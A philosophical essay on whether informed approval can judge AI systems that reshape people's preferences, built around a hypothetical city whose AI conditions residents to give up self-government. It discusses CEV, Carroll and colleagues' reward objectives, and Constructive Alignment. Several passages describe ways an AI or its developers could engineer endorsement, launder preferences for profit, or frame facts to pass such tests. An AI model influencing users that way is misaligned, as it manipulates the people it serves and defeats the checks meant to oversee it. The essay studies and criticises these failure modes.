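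Adding more checks does not produce a natural stopping point. Suppose what is valuable for Carlsmith is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He wonders why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further layer of copies to check the checkers. In practice people stop when time or money runs out, but such limits can't explain why one stopping point defines what is good for a person and the next doesn't.

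Carlsmith allows that all this might matter less than it seems to, because a wide range of procedures, run for long enough, might lead to much the same values. Nobody knows whether they would, and the example of the novel gives some reason to doubt it.

### Ties and conflicts

Some cases without a single best answer are harmless. Railton notes that when A+ puts himself in A's place, he may find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that several lives are equally good for A. He calls this "just pluralistic". If every informed version of Ines would be equally happy for her to take up pottery or join a choir, the test has worked. Either will suit her, so she can pick one at random.

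The situation is very different if half of the informed versions of Ines think the council would greatly change her for the better and the evenings are a waste, while the other half think the reverse. A coin toss would then give her a life that half of them consider a serious mistake.

Averages can make the two situations look the same. In the tie, every informed self gives both options 6 out of 10. In the conflict, half give the council 10 and the evenings 2, and the other half reverse those scores, so both options again average 6. A small bonus can settle the tie but not the conflict. If someone offers Ines free pottery tools, that reasonably settles the choice between pottery and the choir. If the system offers slightly better videos, no informed self changes her mind about the council. But the better videos slightly raise the average for the evenings, so an AI that maximised the average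 would keep the council closed.

A reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when informed selves disagree in this way, the lives may be incomparable. A good theory of wellbeing may not rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't classify every head. This is a sensible reply if the aim is to define a person's good, because a definition can have gaps where its subject does. It is less useful to a city that has to decide whether to hold an election, since doing nothing keeps the system in charge.

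The test can still give a verdict wherever the informed selves agree. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to. The informed versions of Ines who split over the council might all object to the developers keeping the training records private, since even the one who loves her evenings may dislike not having been told. An evaluator could then report that Ines's informed selves oppose the secrecy and disagree about the council, which would be more honest than giving a single score.

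How much the selves agree depends on which ones we count. If we admit every self who knows the facts and reasons without error, some probably won't mind the secrecy, and the whole group may agree on little beyond bricks and cats. A smaller group will agree on more, but someone has to justify each exclusion. If a company could dismiss the self who read the records first by claiming that anger had biased her, it would leave Ines's parliament with only two members, both of whom rank the council below leaving town.

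## Whether informed approval can escape manipulation

A developer could rig the test crudely by discarding an informed self whose verdict it dislikes. It could do so less noticeably by influencing the person to be idealised, the facts she receives, or the experiences she has while becoming informed. If this is easy, informed approval loses much of its advantage over ratings and votes.

### Lies and hidden facts

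Informed approval works best against deception. The AI concierge that brought Lonnie milk with an anti-nausea tablet pleased him because he didn't know he was still dehydrated. Suppose Lonnie rates clear fluids 6 out of 10 and the milk 9. A concierge trained on his ratings will learn to bring the milk. Lonnie-Plus knows about the dehydration, so he might give the fluids 6 and the milk 2. If the hotel could train the concierge on Lonnie-Plus's ratings, the concierge would gain nothing by hiding Lonnie's symptoms.

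Concealment fails for the same reason. An ideal advisor in the contented city knows what is in the developers' records, so keeping them private can't win her approval. This is a large benefit, because many of the worst chatbot conversations depend on a false belief. A user who thanks a chatbot for confirming that the police are stalking her would presumably take back her thanks if she knew they weren't.

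However, correcting a false belief doesn't always remove the preferences it produced. Suppose the city's AI tutor tells five-year-olds that council meetings usually end in fights. At thirty, a resident learns that this was untrue. She drops the belief but may keep the distaste for politics it gave her. Full information does much less about that distaste than about the belief, because the distaste is not a mistake about any fact.

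### Desires that the system installed

Informed-desire and ideal-advisor tests both start from a person's existing concerns. If a system produced those concerns, it has influenced the verdict, even if the person is given honest information. Deeply conditioned desires can survive Brandt's procedure. An ideal advisor may still want her actual self to lose those desires, but only on the basis of some other concern, which the system may also have shaped.

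*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours AI systems that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which, over long interaction, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

 

Suppose the city's developers profit whenever residents talk to its chat characters, and over ten years the system makes those chats the best part of most people's day. An auditor then gives the residents all the facts, including the profits, and asks what they want, and they answer that they want to chat. The developers can now truthfully report that their product meets informed preferences, even though they planned to create that preference for profit.

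Learning where a desire came from puts some people off it. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Betty, who would reject her passion for a cause if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. Residents might react the same way to the auditor's news, and this is a safeguard where people care about the origins of their desires. But a system that runs the schools can weaken that safeguard without lying, just by repeatedly reminding children that every desire comes from somewhere.

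### True facts, chosen and framed

In theory, a manipulator can't influence a fully informed person by selecting which facts she sees, because she already has them all. But anyone who tries to find out what an informed person would say has to brief a real person, or a model of one, with a limited number of facts. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the city. Five each raise a resident's opinion of it by one point, and five each lower it by one. All ten together leave her opinion unchanged, but an entirely true briefing that contains only five of them can move it anywhere from five points up to five points down.

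Selecting what people see can affect them without any argument. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which changes to the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people shifted the emotions they expressed. A system with information about its user can influence her more. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that such a system can learn which arguments convince her, which appeals move her and which framings get past her resistance.

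Framing can change people's preferences even when the facts are identical. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran describe, people liked a medical treatment better when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent mortality rate. A defender of informed approval can answer that someone who reasons without error would notice that 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same result. That is true, and she would then have to react to both descriptions in the same way. But noticing the equivalence doesn't determine whether she should feel as reassured as the first description made her or as worried as the second did.

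The best practical protection is probably to let opponents write part of the briefing. If the developers and their critics each choose five of the ten facts, the resident is likely to hear all ten. This deals fairly well with selective briefing, provided the critics can find out the facts and residents listen to them as patiently as to the developers. A system that has spent twenty years learning how to hold each resident's attention has an advantage over the critics in keeping residents listening.

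### The novel and the bliss machine

The full-information accounts require facts to be vivid as well as known, and vividness often seems to inform people. One of Carlsmith's characters, Denny, knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he vividly imagined what saving those lives means, he would want to give the money away. Few people would call this manipulation, since he would only be taking in something he already knew.

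Other experiences are harder to classify. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but would turn an altruist into an egoist. A requirement to avoid false beliefs doesn't exclude reading it from the altruist's idealisation, and a requirement of full information seems to include it. The novel could be seen as brainwashing or as showing readers a more compelling way to live. The altruist can predict that he would take the second view after reading it, but he can't infer from this which view is right.

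Carlsmith's other case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a machine that induces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Someone who cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change his mind too. He might be missing something about how good the experience is, or the machine might addict him in a way he would then endorse. Travel, fine food and romantic love also act on the brain's reward system, and Carlsmith stipulates that the machine's signals differ from theirs only in strength, so acting on that system is not enough reason to exclude the machine.

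Sobel's defence of idealisation might help here, because it requires information to show a person what an option would really be like for her. By spending an hour in the machine, she learns what the bliss is like, which is relevant information, but she may also develop a craving, which is not information. If she could keep an accurate memory of the hour and lose the craving, her verdict would be worth having. But an accurate memory of intense pleasure may be enough to produce the craving.

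Carlsmith considers a more general test, also from discussion with Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever it was used to promote, that counts against its legitimacy. A fiery orator who can convince people of anything is a dubious influence, and so is a pattern of pixels with the same power. The bliss machine looks suspect by this test, because people would presumably come to think highly of sorting buttons if it delivered the same reward while they did that. The AI tutor that conditioned Ruth looks suspect too, since it could have made her want almost anything by praising her for it.

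The test also rules out some influences that most people accept. A woman who loves the town she grew up in would have loved a different town if her parents had moved, and the same is true of much of what people feel about their families. The test also permits persuasion that works because of its content. The egoist novel may work this way, since it might have no effect if it told a different story. Carlsmith worries that some ideas could take over a mind because of their content, and that anyone seeking full information would eventually encounter them.

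The reason for applying the test depends on whether informed approval makes things good or is evidence that they are good. People usually distrust an all-purpose orator because he is no guide to the truth. As Carlsmith notes, someone who thinks informed approval makes things good can't give this reason, because on that view there is no independent truth for the orator to get wrong. Someone who treats informed approval as evidence can give it, because if the orator could have won approval for any city, his listeners would approve whether or not the city was good. Their approval is then as uninformative as the residents' unanimous vote.

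### One future and four verdicts

Suppose Nadia was thirty and sat on the city council when the system arrived. She is now fifty and hasn't been to a meeting in years. An evaluator wants to know whether she would approve, if informed, of another twenty years of the city as it is. He has to decide whether to inform Nadia as she was at thirty or as she is now, and whether to give her only the facts or also a simulated year of council work and a simulated year of pleasant evenings.

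Suppose Nadia approves of the city if she likes the evenings more than she wants a say in how the city runs. At thirty, after hearing the facts, she wants a say with strength 8 and the evenings with strength 3. At fifty, she wants a say with strength 2 and the evenings with strength 7. A simulated year adds 6 points to her desire for a life only if that life is unfamiliar. At thirty she already knows council work, so only the year of evenings changes her. At fifty she already knows the evenings, so only the year on the council changes her.

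| Starting self | Facts only | Facts and a simulated year of each life |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia at thirty, before the system | Say 8, evenings 3: she rejects the city | Say 8, evenings 9: she approves |
| Nadia at fifty, after twenty years of it | Say 2, evenings 7: she approves | Say 8, evenings 7: she rejects the city |

Nobody has lied to any of these four versions of Nadia, and they all know the same facts. Changing either the starting self or the type of information reverses the verdict.

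A defender might say that the simulated years count as further information, so the evaluator should ignore the facts-only column. But the two Nadias who have experienced both lives still disagree. He might instead say that the 6 points are partly novelty and will wear off. If half of them do, the younger Nadia is left with 8 against 6 and rejects the city, while the older one has 5 against 7 and approves. These results match those in the facts-only column, and the verdict depends on which self the evaluator starts from.

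The numbers are invented, and in a real case all four verdicts might agree. The choice of starting self and experience would then matter much less, and the result would be considerably more convincing. But a developer who wants approval and expects the verdicts to differ can look for a combination that produces it. He can give present-day residents an honest leaflet, or offer newcomers from outside the city an honest free trial.

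### Looking for a self that the system has not shaped

The most direct remedy is to start from the person as she was before the AI influenced her. This would put the younger Nadia's wishes first. It helps less with Ines, who was ten when the system arrived, and not at all with a child born last year. The earlier self may also have had faults that the system corrected. A man might have despised his neighbours' religion until an AI tutor introduced him to some of those neighbours, and it would be perverse to judge his education by that earlier contempt.

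Giving the earlier self full information answers part of this objection. If his contempt rested on false stories about the neighbours, his informed earlier self would lose it and welcome the tutoring. Other good influences are harder to approve in advance. A teenager who finds string quartets dull can know every fact about them and still see no point in learning to listen. If education gives people new concerns as well as new facts, the informed earlier self will undervalue some of the best education.

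Another remedy is to ask what the person would have become without the AI. Nadia might have tired of meetings by fifty even if the system had never existed. This baseline allows for ordinary growth, but someone has to specify what would have happened without the AI. The city might have kept its old council, or bought a worse system from another company. The choice can be arbitrary even in simple models. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing the user ordinary news as doing nothing, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

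People also influence one another, so even a resident who never used the system would have changed when her friends did. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a whole population rather than a single user for this kind of reason, and examines how the effects of alignment depend on people's social ties and on how much they differ. To find out what Nadia would have wanted without the system, an evaluator would also have to imagine how the rest of her city would have developed without it.

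An evaluator could instead look at how a desire came about. Richard Arneson's *Desire Formation and Human Good* and Connie Rosati's *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, both from 2006, discuss how the way people form their desires bears on their good. Such a test is attractive for AI because it could permit a large change with a good history and forbid a small one with a bad history.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction among changes in people's moral judgments over time. Developers should follow some changes, such as those that come from considering all the information, and might want to ignore others, so they need to know what caused each change. For example, two residents who no longer want a council seat could give the same ratings even though one thought it over after a difficult term in office and the other drifted away as her evenings filled up.

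Sharma and colleagues had to draw this line in practice when they built a classifier to tell harm from learning. They instructed it to count a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. Regretting an action only because it turned out badly doesn't count as a sign that the AI distorted her values. These rules are sensible for a single conversation, but over twenty years, the people the system changes most thoroughly are the least likely to regret it. The older Nadia may feel that her love of quiet evenings is entirely her own.

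A better test may be whether the process would have responded to the person's reasons. A good teacher who meets a strong objection to something she has taught will reconsider it. The city's training would have gone on favouring smaller wants however good a resident's reasons for keeping her ambitions. This test explains fairly well why most adult education is acceptable and the city's training isn't.

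It is too strict for small children, who learn to share toys through praise and stickers long before they can follow an argument for sharing. We could allow such methods if they leave a child better able to question later what she has learned. By that standard the AI tutor harmed Ruth, since she grew up wanting its praise too much to examine that wish. But a strict religious school might reply that it would rather strengthen a child's faith than her ability to question it. An evaluator who overrules the school relies on a view about which abilities are worth having.

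### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues give mathematical versions of several of these remedies. The closest to informed approval is privileged reward, which treats a single cognitive state θ* as the right one and has the AI maximise the expected sum of the rewards judged from that state, R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), over all steps. They list coherent extrapolated volition as an example, along with methods that correct people's feedback for cognitive biases. They see nothing wrong with this objective if developers choose a θ* that leads to good behaviour, but they think this is hard to do in complex settings.

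The AI can gain by changing people even though θ* never moves. One example is Derek, the reluctant poet, whom Carroll and colleagues adapted from a case of Derek Parfit's. Suppose each step of a poet's life is worth 10 by Derek's ambitious standards, but −10 by the standards he holds once he is living it. Ten steps of that life are then worth 100 by the first standard and −100 by the second. If developers privilege the ambitious standard, the best policy turns Derek into someone who rejects that standard.

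More information may not change this. Derek can know exactly how miserable he will be and still want to write, so his informed approval may support the same policy. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Carroll and colleagues call the outcome undesirable but accept that readers may disagree, and many people admire artists who choose good work over contentment. Either way, the example refutes the idea that a fixed standard removes the motive to change people.

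In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. An AI can get him to drink two units by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. The result scores 0 by his original standards, up from −1, but −5 by his new ones, because he is now anxious and still short of his target.

Natural shifts reward formalizes the question of what the person would have become without the AI. At each step, it averages the scores from every cognitive state the person might have been in if the AI had done nothing, weighted by the probability of each state. Suppose that without the system, Nadia at fifty would have had a 70% chance of still wanting a council and a 30% chance of having lost interest. If she would give the closed council −10 in the first case and 5 in the second, the score is 0.7 × (−10)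 + 0.3 × 5 = −5.5. The system can't raise this score by making the actual Nadia lose interest.

That is a clear gain over real-time and final reward. But natural shifts reward loses the benefit of helping people develop better standards than they would have reached on their own. It also fails to help Derek. Without the AI he never becomes a poet, so he keeps his ambition, and the objective scores every outcome by that ambition, which favours making him write.

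### When every self has a veto

The last objective, ParetoUD, avoids choosing among the selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, judged from every cognitive state the person could reach, its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction. Under ParetoUD, the policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good by every self's standards and better by at least one's.

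ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can persuade Taylor to do either, and each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up with. But both future selves and the undecided Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career and rules out leaving Taylor stuck. It doesn't require anyone to compare how strongly different selves feel, a comparison that caused so much trouble for Ines's parliament.

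In most cases of influence, a person's different selves agree less. The tired Diana rates a nudge to exercise far below being left alone, so her veto means that the AI trainer may never nudge her, however grateful the energised Diana would be. The original Bob likewise vetoes the conspiracy theories. In both cases the only policy left is inaction, which always passes because it is at least as good as itself. The same principle would make it hard for a school to teach fractions to a child who dislikes them.

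Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. That seems right, but they overstate the reason when they say that inaction always passes. It always meets the unanimity requirement, but in Taylor's case it fails the efficiency requirement. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very conservative. They suggest that if no action would be good by every self's standards, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

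Carroll and colleagues consider cognitive states that nobody can reach, which would include an ideal advisor's. ParetoUD requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every state considered, so including the advisor's state would add a requirement without relaxing the others. The advisor could block a policy that all the ordinary selves want, but could not get one approved over their objections.

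The result also depends on what inaction means, and after twenty years two readings are defensible. If it means switching the city's system off, the younger Nadia, who wants her council back, can veto any policy that keeps the system running. If it means leaving the system as it is, the older Nadia, who likes her evenings, can veto any reform.

Even influence that looks objectionable can pass the unanimity test. According to Carroll and colleagues, frightening the man about dehydration passes, though they rate the case as hard to judge. The frightened man is anxious whichever policy he scores, so his anxiety counts equally for both and does not affect the comparison. His preference then depends only on being closer to his target with two units than with one. In the mathematical model, each self can score what happens to him but cannot directly score the change from one self to another. Carroll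 and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can express preferences about being influenced.

### Constructive Alignment

In a proposal presented at a workshop in January 2026, Kanwal and Tran say that developers should stop trying to avoid influencing people's preferences. They think people always form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so the task is to govern how AI systems change those preferences. Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's real wellbeing over time, subject to five constraints. The table applies each constraint to the contented city.

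| Constraint | What it limits | The contented city |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as passing wants and lasting values | Probably passes, since few ambitions remain for the videos to conflict with |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the person's final preferences | Passes, since every resident votes to keep the system |
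| Bounded influence | The distance between a person's preferences and those she would have had under a baseline policy | Fails if the baseline is a city without the system |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that affect what the person wants | Fails if the system misleads people, but could pass if it is open with them |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants | May pass, since the residents' wants are now clear and steady |

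Reflective endorsement is the constraint most like informed approval, and it is the easiest for a system to engineer. Kanwal and Tran introduce it because people sometimes regret what they wanted in the moment and value what they found hard. But the system has shaped the person who looks back, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. The empowerment constraint has a related problem. It requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure of their preferences, but a system that has made those preferences simple and stable will be less unsure of them, and so less bound to keep options open.

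Most of the protection therefore comes from bounded influence. Suppose Nadia's wish for a say would have stayed at 8 under the baseline, but the system lowers it by 0.1 a month. Kanwal and Tran cap both the gap at any one time and the running total of the gaps. If the first cap is 1, the system breaches it in the eleventh month, when the gap reaches 1.1. If the second cap is 20, the system breaches it in the twentieth month, when the total reaches 21. They describe the first cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far Nadia's wish can be from the baseline. That is better here, because a slow enough drift could continue forever without breaking a speed limit.

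The formula can miss influence because it compares *expected* preferences. Suppose a news feed has an even chance of moving a moderate, at 5 on a political scale from 0 to 10, to either extreme. Her expected position is still 5, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix this, and Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of measure open.

The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran say it should suit the setting, and for education they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. This lets a child change a great deal, as she should, without giving the AI unlimited freedom. An AI tutor might still exceed that limit just by being unusually inspiring. Kanwal and Tran also admit that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence, since respecting a person's agency may then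 require changing what she wants.

A generous limit on preference change brings back the risk of engineered endorsement. Any limit that allows a good tutor to turn a bored child into a keen historian also allows a bad tutor to turn her into a contented customer, because the formula measures only how far her preferences move, not in what direction. In either case, if the tutor tells her nothing false and she is pleased with the result, she will endorse it at the end.

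Kanwal and Tran mention that developers could look for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. For the contented city, much would depend on when that period began. If it covered the first few years, it would include residents who still wanted a say and could see they were losing it. If it covered only the last five, it would include only people who had long since stopped minding that loss.

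## From one person's informed approval to everyone's

Suppose an evaluator finds out, without manipulating anyone, what two residents of the contented city would want if they were fully informed. Nadia would want the council back, and Ines would want to keep her evenings as they are. Each has an ideal advisor who speaks only for her, but both have to live with the same decision about the council. Judging a shared future by informed approval therefore requires a way to combine many people's verdicts into one.

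### Brandt's moral code

Brandt moved from one person to many by first asking which desires are rational, then asking what moral code a person with rational desires would support for the society she lived in. John Langan explains in *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory*, a review of Brandt's book and four others, that Brandt saw a moral code as a social system made up mainly of shared motives and attitudes of approval and disapproval. People have to learn the code and live by it, so it must suit the average person's intelligence, selfishness and impulsiveness. Rational people choose the code for ordinary people, much as A+ gives advice for A.

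Brandt thought that even selfish rational people would support the basic protections of criminal law. He believed that rational people normally have benevolent desires too, which would lead them to protect those who can neither help nor harm them, such as future generations. He thought they would prefer a code with several principles, which can conflict but together aim to maximise welfare. This code would favour equal shares, with additions for need and incentives.

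Brandt did not expect everyone in a society to accept the code or agree on every principle. This is realistic, but it doesn't help if Nadia and Ines disagree about the principle that matters. He also measured welfare by happiness rather than satisfied desires, and argued that people can compare happiness well enough to choose policies. A code that maximises happiness may give little reason to object to a city as contented as this one.

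In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects to Brandt's step from rational desire to a moral code. Brandt argued that a perfectly benevolent rational person would support whatever system maximised expected happiness. Piper replies that this assumes its conclusion, since such a person already wants to maximise happiness. Brandt conceded that cognitive psychotherapy may not make a selfish person benevolent, and Piper thinks the facts might even make a benevolent person more selfish. Brandt could answer that most people are somewhat benevolent and that it is useful to know which code suits them. But then the step from one person's good to everyone's depends on their benevolence and has little to do with full information.

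### Railton's social standard

Railton builds equality into the standard, so he doesn't need anyone to be benevolent. He holds that what is morally right is what it would be rational to approve of, given full and vivid information, if everyone's interests counted equally. He calls this rationality "from a social point of view", and he accepts that it may conflict with what is rational for an individual. So Ines could learn that closing the council was wrong and still have no reason of her own to want it back.

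The standard requires a way to compare different people's interests. Railton suggests that I imagine being each person in turn and compare how much it would matter to me, as that person, to have their interest satisfied. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable and similar answers.

David Gauthier, in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, criticised a similar idea of Harsanyi's. Harsanyi held that an impartial person would choose a society as though she had an equal chance of being anyone in it, and would therefore pick the one with the highest average satisfaction. Gauthier replied that how much I want to be someone is not the same as how satisfied that person is. Many people, for example, would rather be John Stuart Mill's dissatisfied Socrates than his satisfied fool. Two evaluators could agree exactly on how strongly Nadia and Ines feel and still disagree about which of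 them they would rather be.

An evaluator could set her own preferences aside and average everyone else's. Gauthier objected that the choice would then reflect nobody's point of view, so no one who knows who she is has to accept it as fair. He preferred to model morality on a bargain, which reflects every point of view. Railton's wording partly avoids the objection, since he asks how much something would matter to a person in Ines's position. But it relies on evaluators being able to keep their opinion of Ines out of the answer.

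Railton also thought that societies can learn to approximate the standard. When a society discounts a group's interests, the group's members tend to become discontented and press for change, sometimes before anyone believes the society is unjust. This works only if people's wants reflect their interests, and Railton noted that socialisation can prevent that. The contented city has no unrest to learn from. Future generations can't protest, so they depend on living people who care about them.

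### Coherent extrapolated volition

Brandt and Railton were defining what is right. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted to specify what a superintelligent AI should do. He proposed that it carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want after four changes:

- They know more. The thirsty man with the glass of bleach, for example, would want water.
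- They think faster, or better. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler method.
- They are more the people they wish they were. In one example, a man called Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his earlier plan.
- They have grown up further together, so that the extrapolation includes their influence on one another.

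Yudkowsky described three ways the result can be unclear. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and demand one if she didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. The distance is short for Lonnie's preference for clear fluids and very long for galaxy Joe's love of the mirror world.

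The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that they strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and face no strong opposition. The strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but if each wish counted in proportion to its strength, 10 people with wishes of strength 7 would outweigh 60 people with wishes of strength 1, by 70 to 60.

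Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the wishes come from very distant selves. If there were an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with them. This limits the damage an alienated advisor could do, since it could warn people off a course of action more easily than impose one.

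Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open and wait for them to decide. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. A friendly AI should keep them from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with the toppings. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending or shut down safely, because forcing an answer would mean answering a different question. *SIAI CV critique* points out that an AI that stands down does not stop other people from building a superintelligence by other means.

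Yudkowsky had doubts about the coherence rules within two days and left them in the essay. If every change requires broad agreement, people may never be able to replace the programmers' first attempt. He came to think that the first extrapolation should mainly determine what arrangement people want next, and that an outcome that won strongly enough might have to rewrite the process completely. That would make mistakes easier to correct but weaken the protection the 10% seemed to have.

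The wishes to be extrapolated are those of everyone alive, and the programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's. Arbital includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, since they will live in the resulting future. It leaves out animals and the dead, arguing that living people who care enough can use some of their own influence to protect animals or honour the dead. It defends this boundary as simple and as giving living people little reason to fight over the AI.

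A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that it is obvious whom to include and how to weight them. Others might weight people by their present influence, or include everyone who has ever lived, or everyone who would have lived in future generations. The commenter adds that equal weighting takes much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, so it seems an odd way to keep them from fighting. This is a good objection if equal weighting is meant to prevent conflict, but it doesn't show that equal weighting is unfair.

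### Growing together or bargaining

An AI could extrapolate Nadia and Ines separately and let the extrapolated versions bargain, or it could extrapolate them together, so that they argue and influence each other. Yudkowsky prefers the second, arguing that people don't form their values in isolation and that company can make them kinder. For example, Ines might come to like councils because Nadia took her to a good debate.

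She might also give in because Nadia is more forceful. A minority that grows up alongside a persuasive majority may have no distinct wishes left to bargain with. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolation ignore social influences that people would not want included, such as trashy television. But what people would reject may depend on who has influenced them, so this exclusion works best where they already agree about which influences are bad.

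Yudkowsky's other argument is that a collective process can decide to give every individual her own wish, but a purely individual process can't later be made collective. Under an individual process, nobody could repair the rules for how individuals affect one another if the programmers got them wrong. He also worries that a six-month-old infant, who has no wish to become an adult, might turn into something very strange if extrapolated alone.

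One of Yudkowsky's questioners was uneasy that a majority could coerce people in this way. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of humanity cohered around selfish wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility but declines to write a list of rights into the first process because he expects he would get some of them wrong. Bargaining between separately extrapolated people protects a minority better, if the terms are fair.

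### Two groups and one city

Suppose the contented city has 1,000 residents, all fully informed. 600 of them prefer free evenings to self-government, and 400 prefer the reverse. The city can keep the system as it is, restore a full council on which every adult must take a turn, or share power by having a small council of volunteers oversee the schools and the system's training. The table shows how each resident rates these options.

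| Option | Each of the 600 | Each of the 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system | 6 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Share power | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Restore the full council | 2 | 10 | 5,200 |

Requiring **unanimity** protects whatever is already in place, as it did when each of Nadia's selves had a veto. Here it keeps the current system, because any change would make the 600 worse off.

**Majority rule** also keeps the system, by 600 votes to 400. Compared with the full council, each member of the majority gains 4 points and each member of the minority loses 9.

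**Equal weighting** adds up everyone's points, and restoring the council wins. As in Ines's parliament, the winner depends on how the points compare. If the 400's points deserved half as much weight, sharing power would win.

**Bargaining** can settle the choice, but the result depends on what happens without a deal. A standard method, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of the two groups' gains over what each would get without a deal. If no deal means losing both the system and the council, and both groups rate that at 0, the products are 6 × 1 = 6 for keeping the system, 5 × 5 = 25 for sharing power and 2 × 10 = 20 for the full council, so sharing power wins. But if no deal means that the system stays, the 600 already get 6 points and will refuse both alternatives.

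So the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. One arrangement that seems fair is to let a randomly drawn resident decide. There is then a 60% chance that the system stays and a 40% chance that the full council returns. On average, the draw gives each of the 600 a score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, and each of the 400 a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. Both groups would rather share power, which gives each resident 5 points.

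This works because neither group wants to hurt the other. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing how it fails when one group does. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. If heaven is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0, and hell is worth −100, a random draw gives the other 99% an expected 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to accept nothing, so the 1% can demand the whole future in return for calling off the draw. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random draw as a starting point for bargaining.

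The city could avoid the conflict by splitting into two districts, one with a council and one without, if residents cared only about their own lives. But a separate district won't satisfy Nadia if she objects to anyone's children growing up under the system. The commenter on Arbital's page says more generally that many people have wishes about the world at large, and that these wishes almost always compete for resources.

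### People the future creates

All 1,000 residents exist whichever option the city chooses. But over fifty years, the choice will affect who is born, how many people there are and what they grow up wanting. Suppose the city has three plans for its next generation. In the first, 1,000 children get a broad schooling and grow up wanting many things, some of them hard to get. In the second, AI tutors raise 10,000 children to love pleasant chats. In the third, 1,000 children grow up to do the city's unpleasant work. The present residents are fully informed but care mostly about their own comfort.

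| Plan | Each present resident | Each child, once grown | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad schooling | 8 | 6 | 14,000 | 7 |
| Easily pleased children | 3 | 9 | 93,000 | 8.5 |
| Unpleasant work | 9 | −5 | 4,000 | 2 |

If everyone's approval counts and the city maximises the total, it should create as many easily pleased people as it can. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a related result the "repugnant conclusion", that enough lives barely worth living outweigh any smaller number of excellent ones. Maximising the average instead removes the reward for adding people, but here the average still favours the plan with easily pleased children. Full information may not change their approval, just as it did not change Ruth's after her AI tutor had conditioned her. As with Mill's fool, their satisfaction does not settle whether anyone choosing between the plans should prefer to create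 such lives.

If only present residents count, the city chooses the third plan, and the people who will do the work have no say. Arbital's defence of counting only living people depends on the living caring about everyone else, as Brandt relied on the benevolence of rational people. This protects future people only as far as the present generation cares about them, though many parents do care a great deal about their descendants.

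Arbital considers a case in which 90% of humanity, even when extrapolated, would like a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would disregard others if it had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This might well prevent the slavery, but the artificial people have no vote at any stage.

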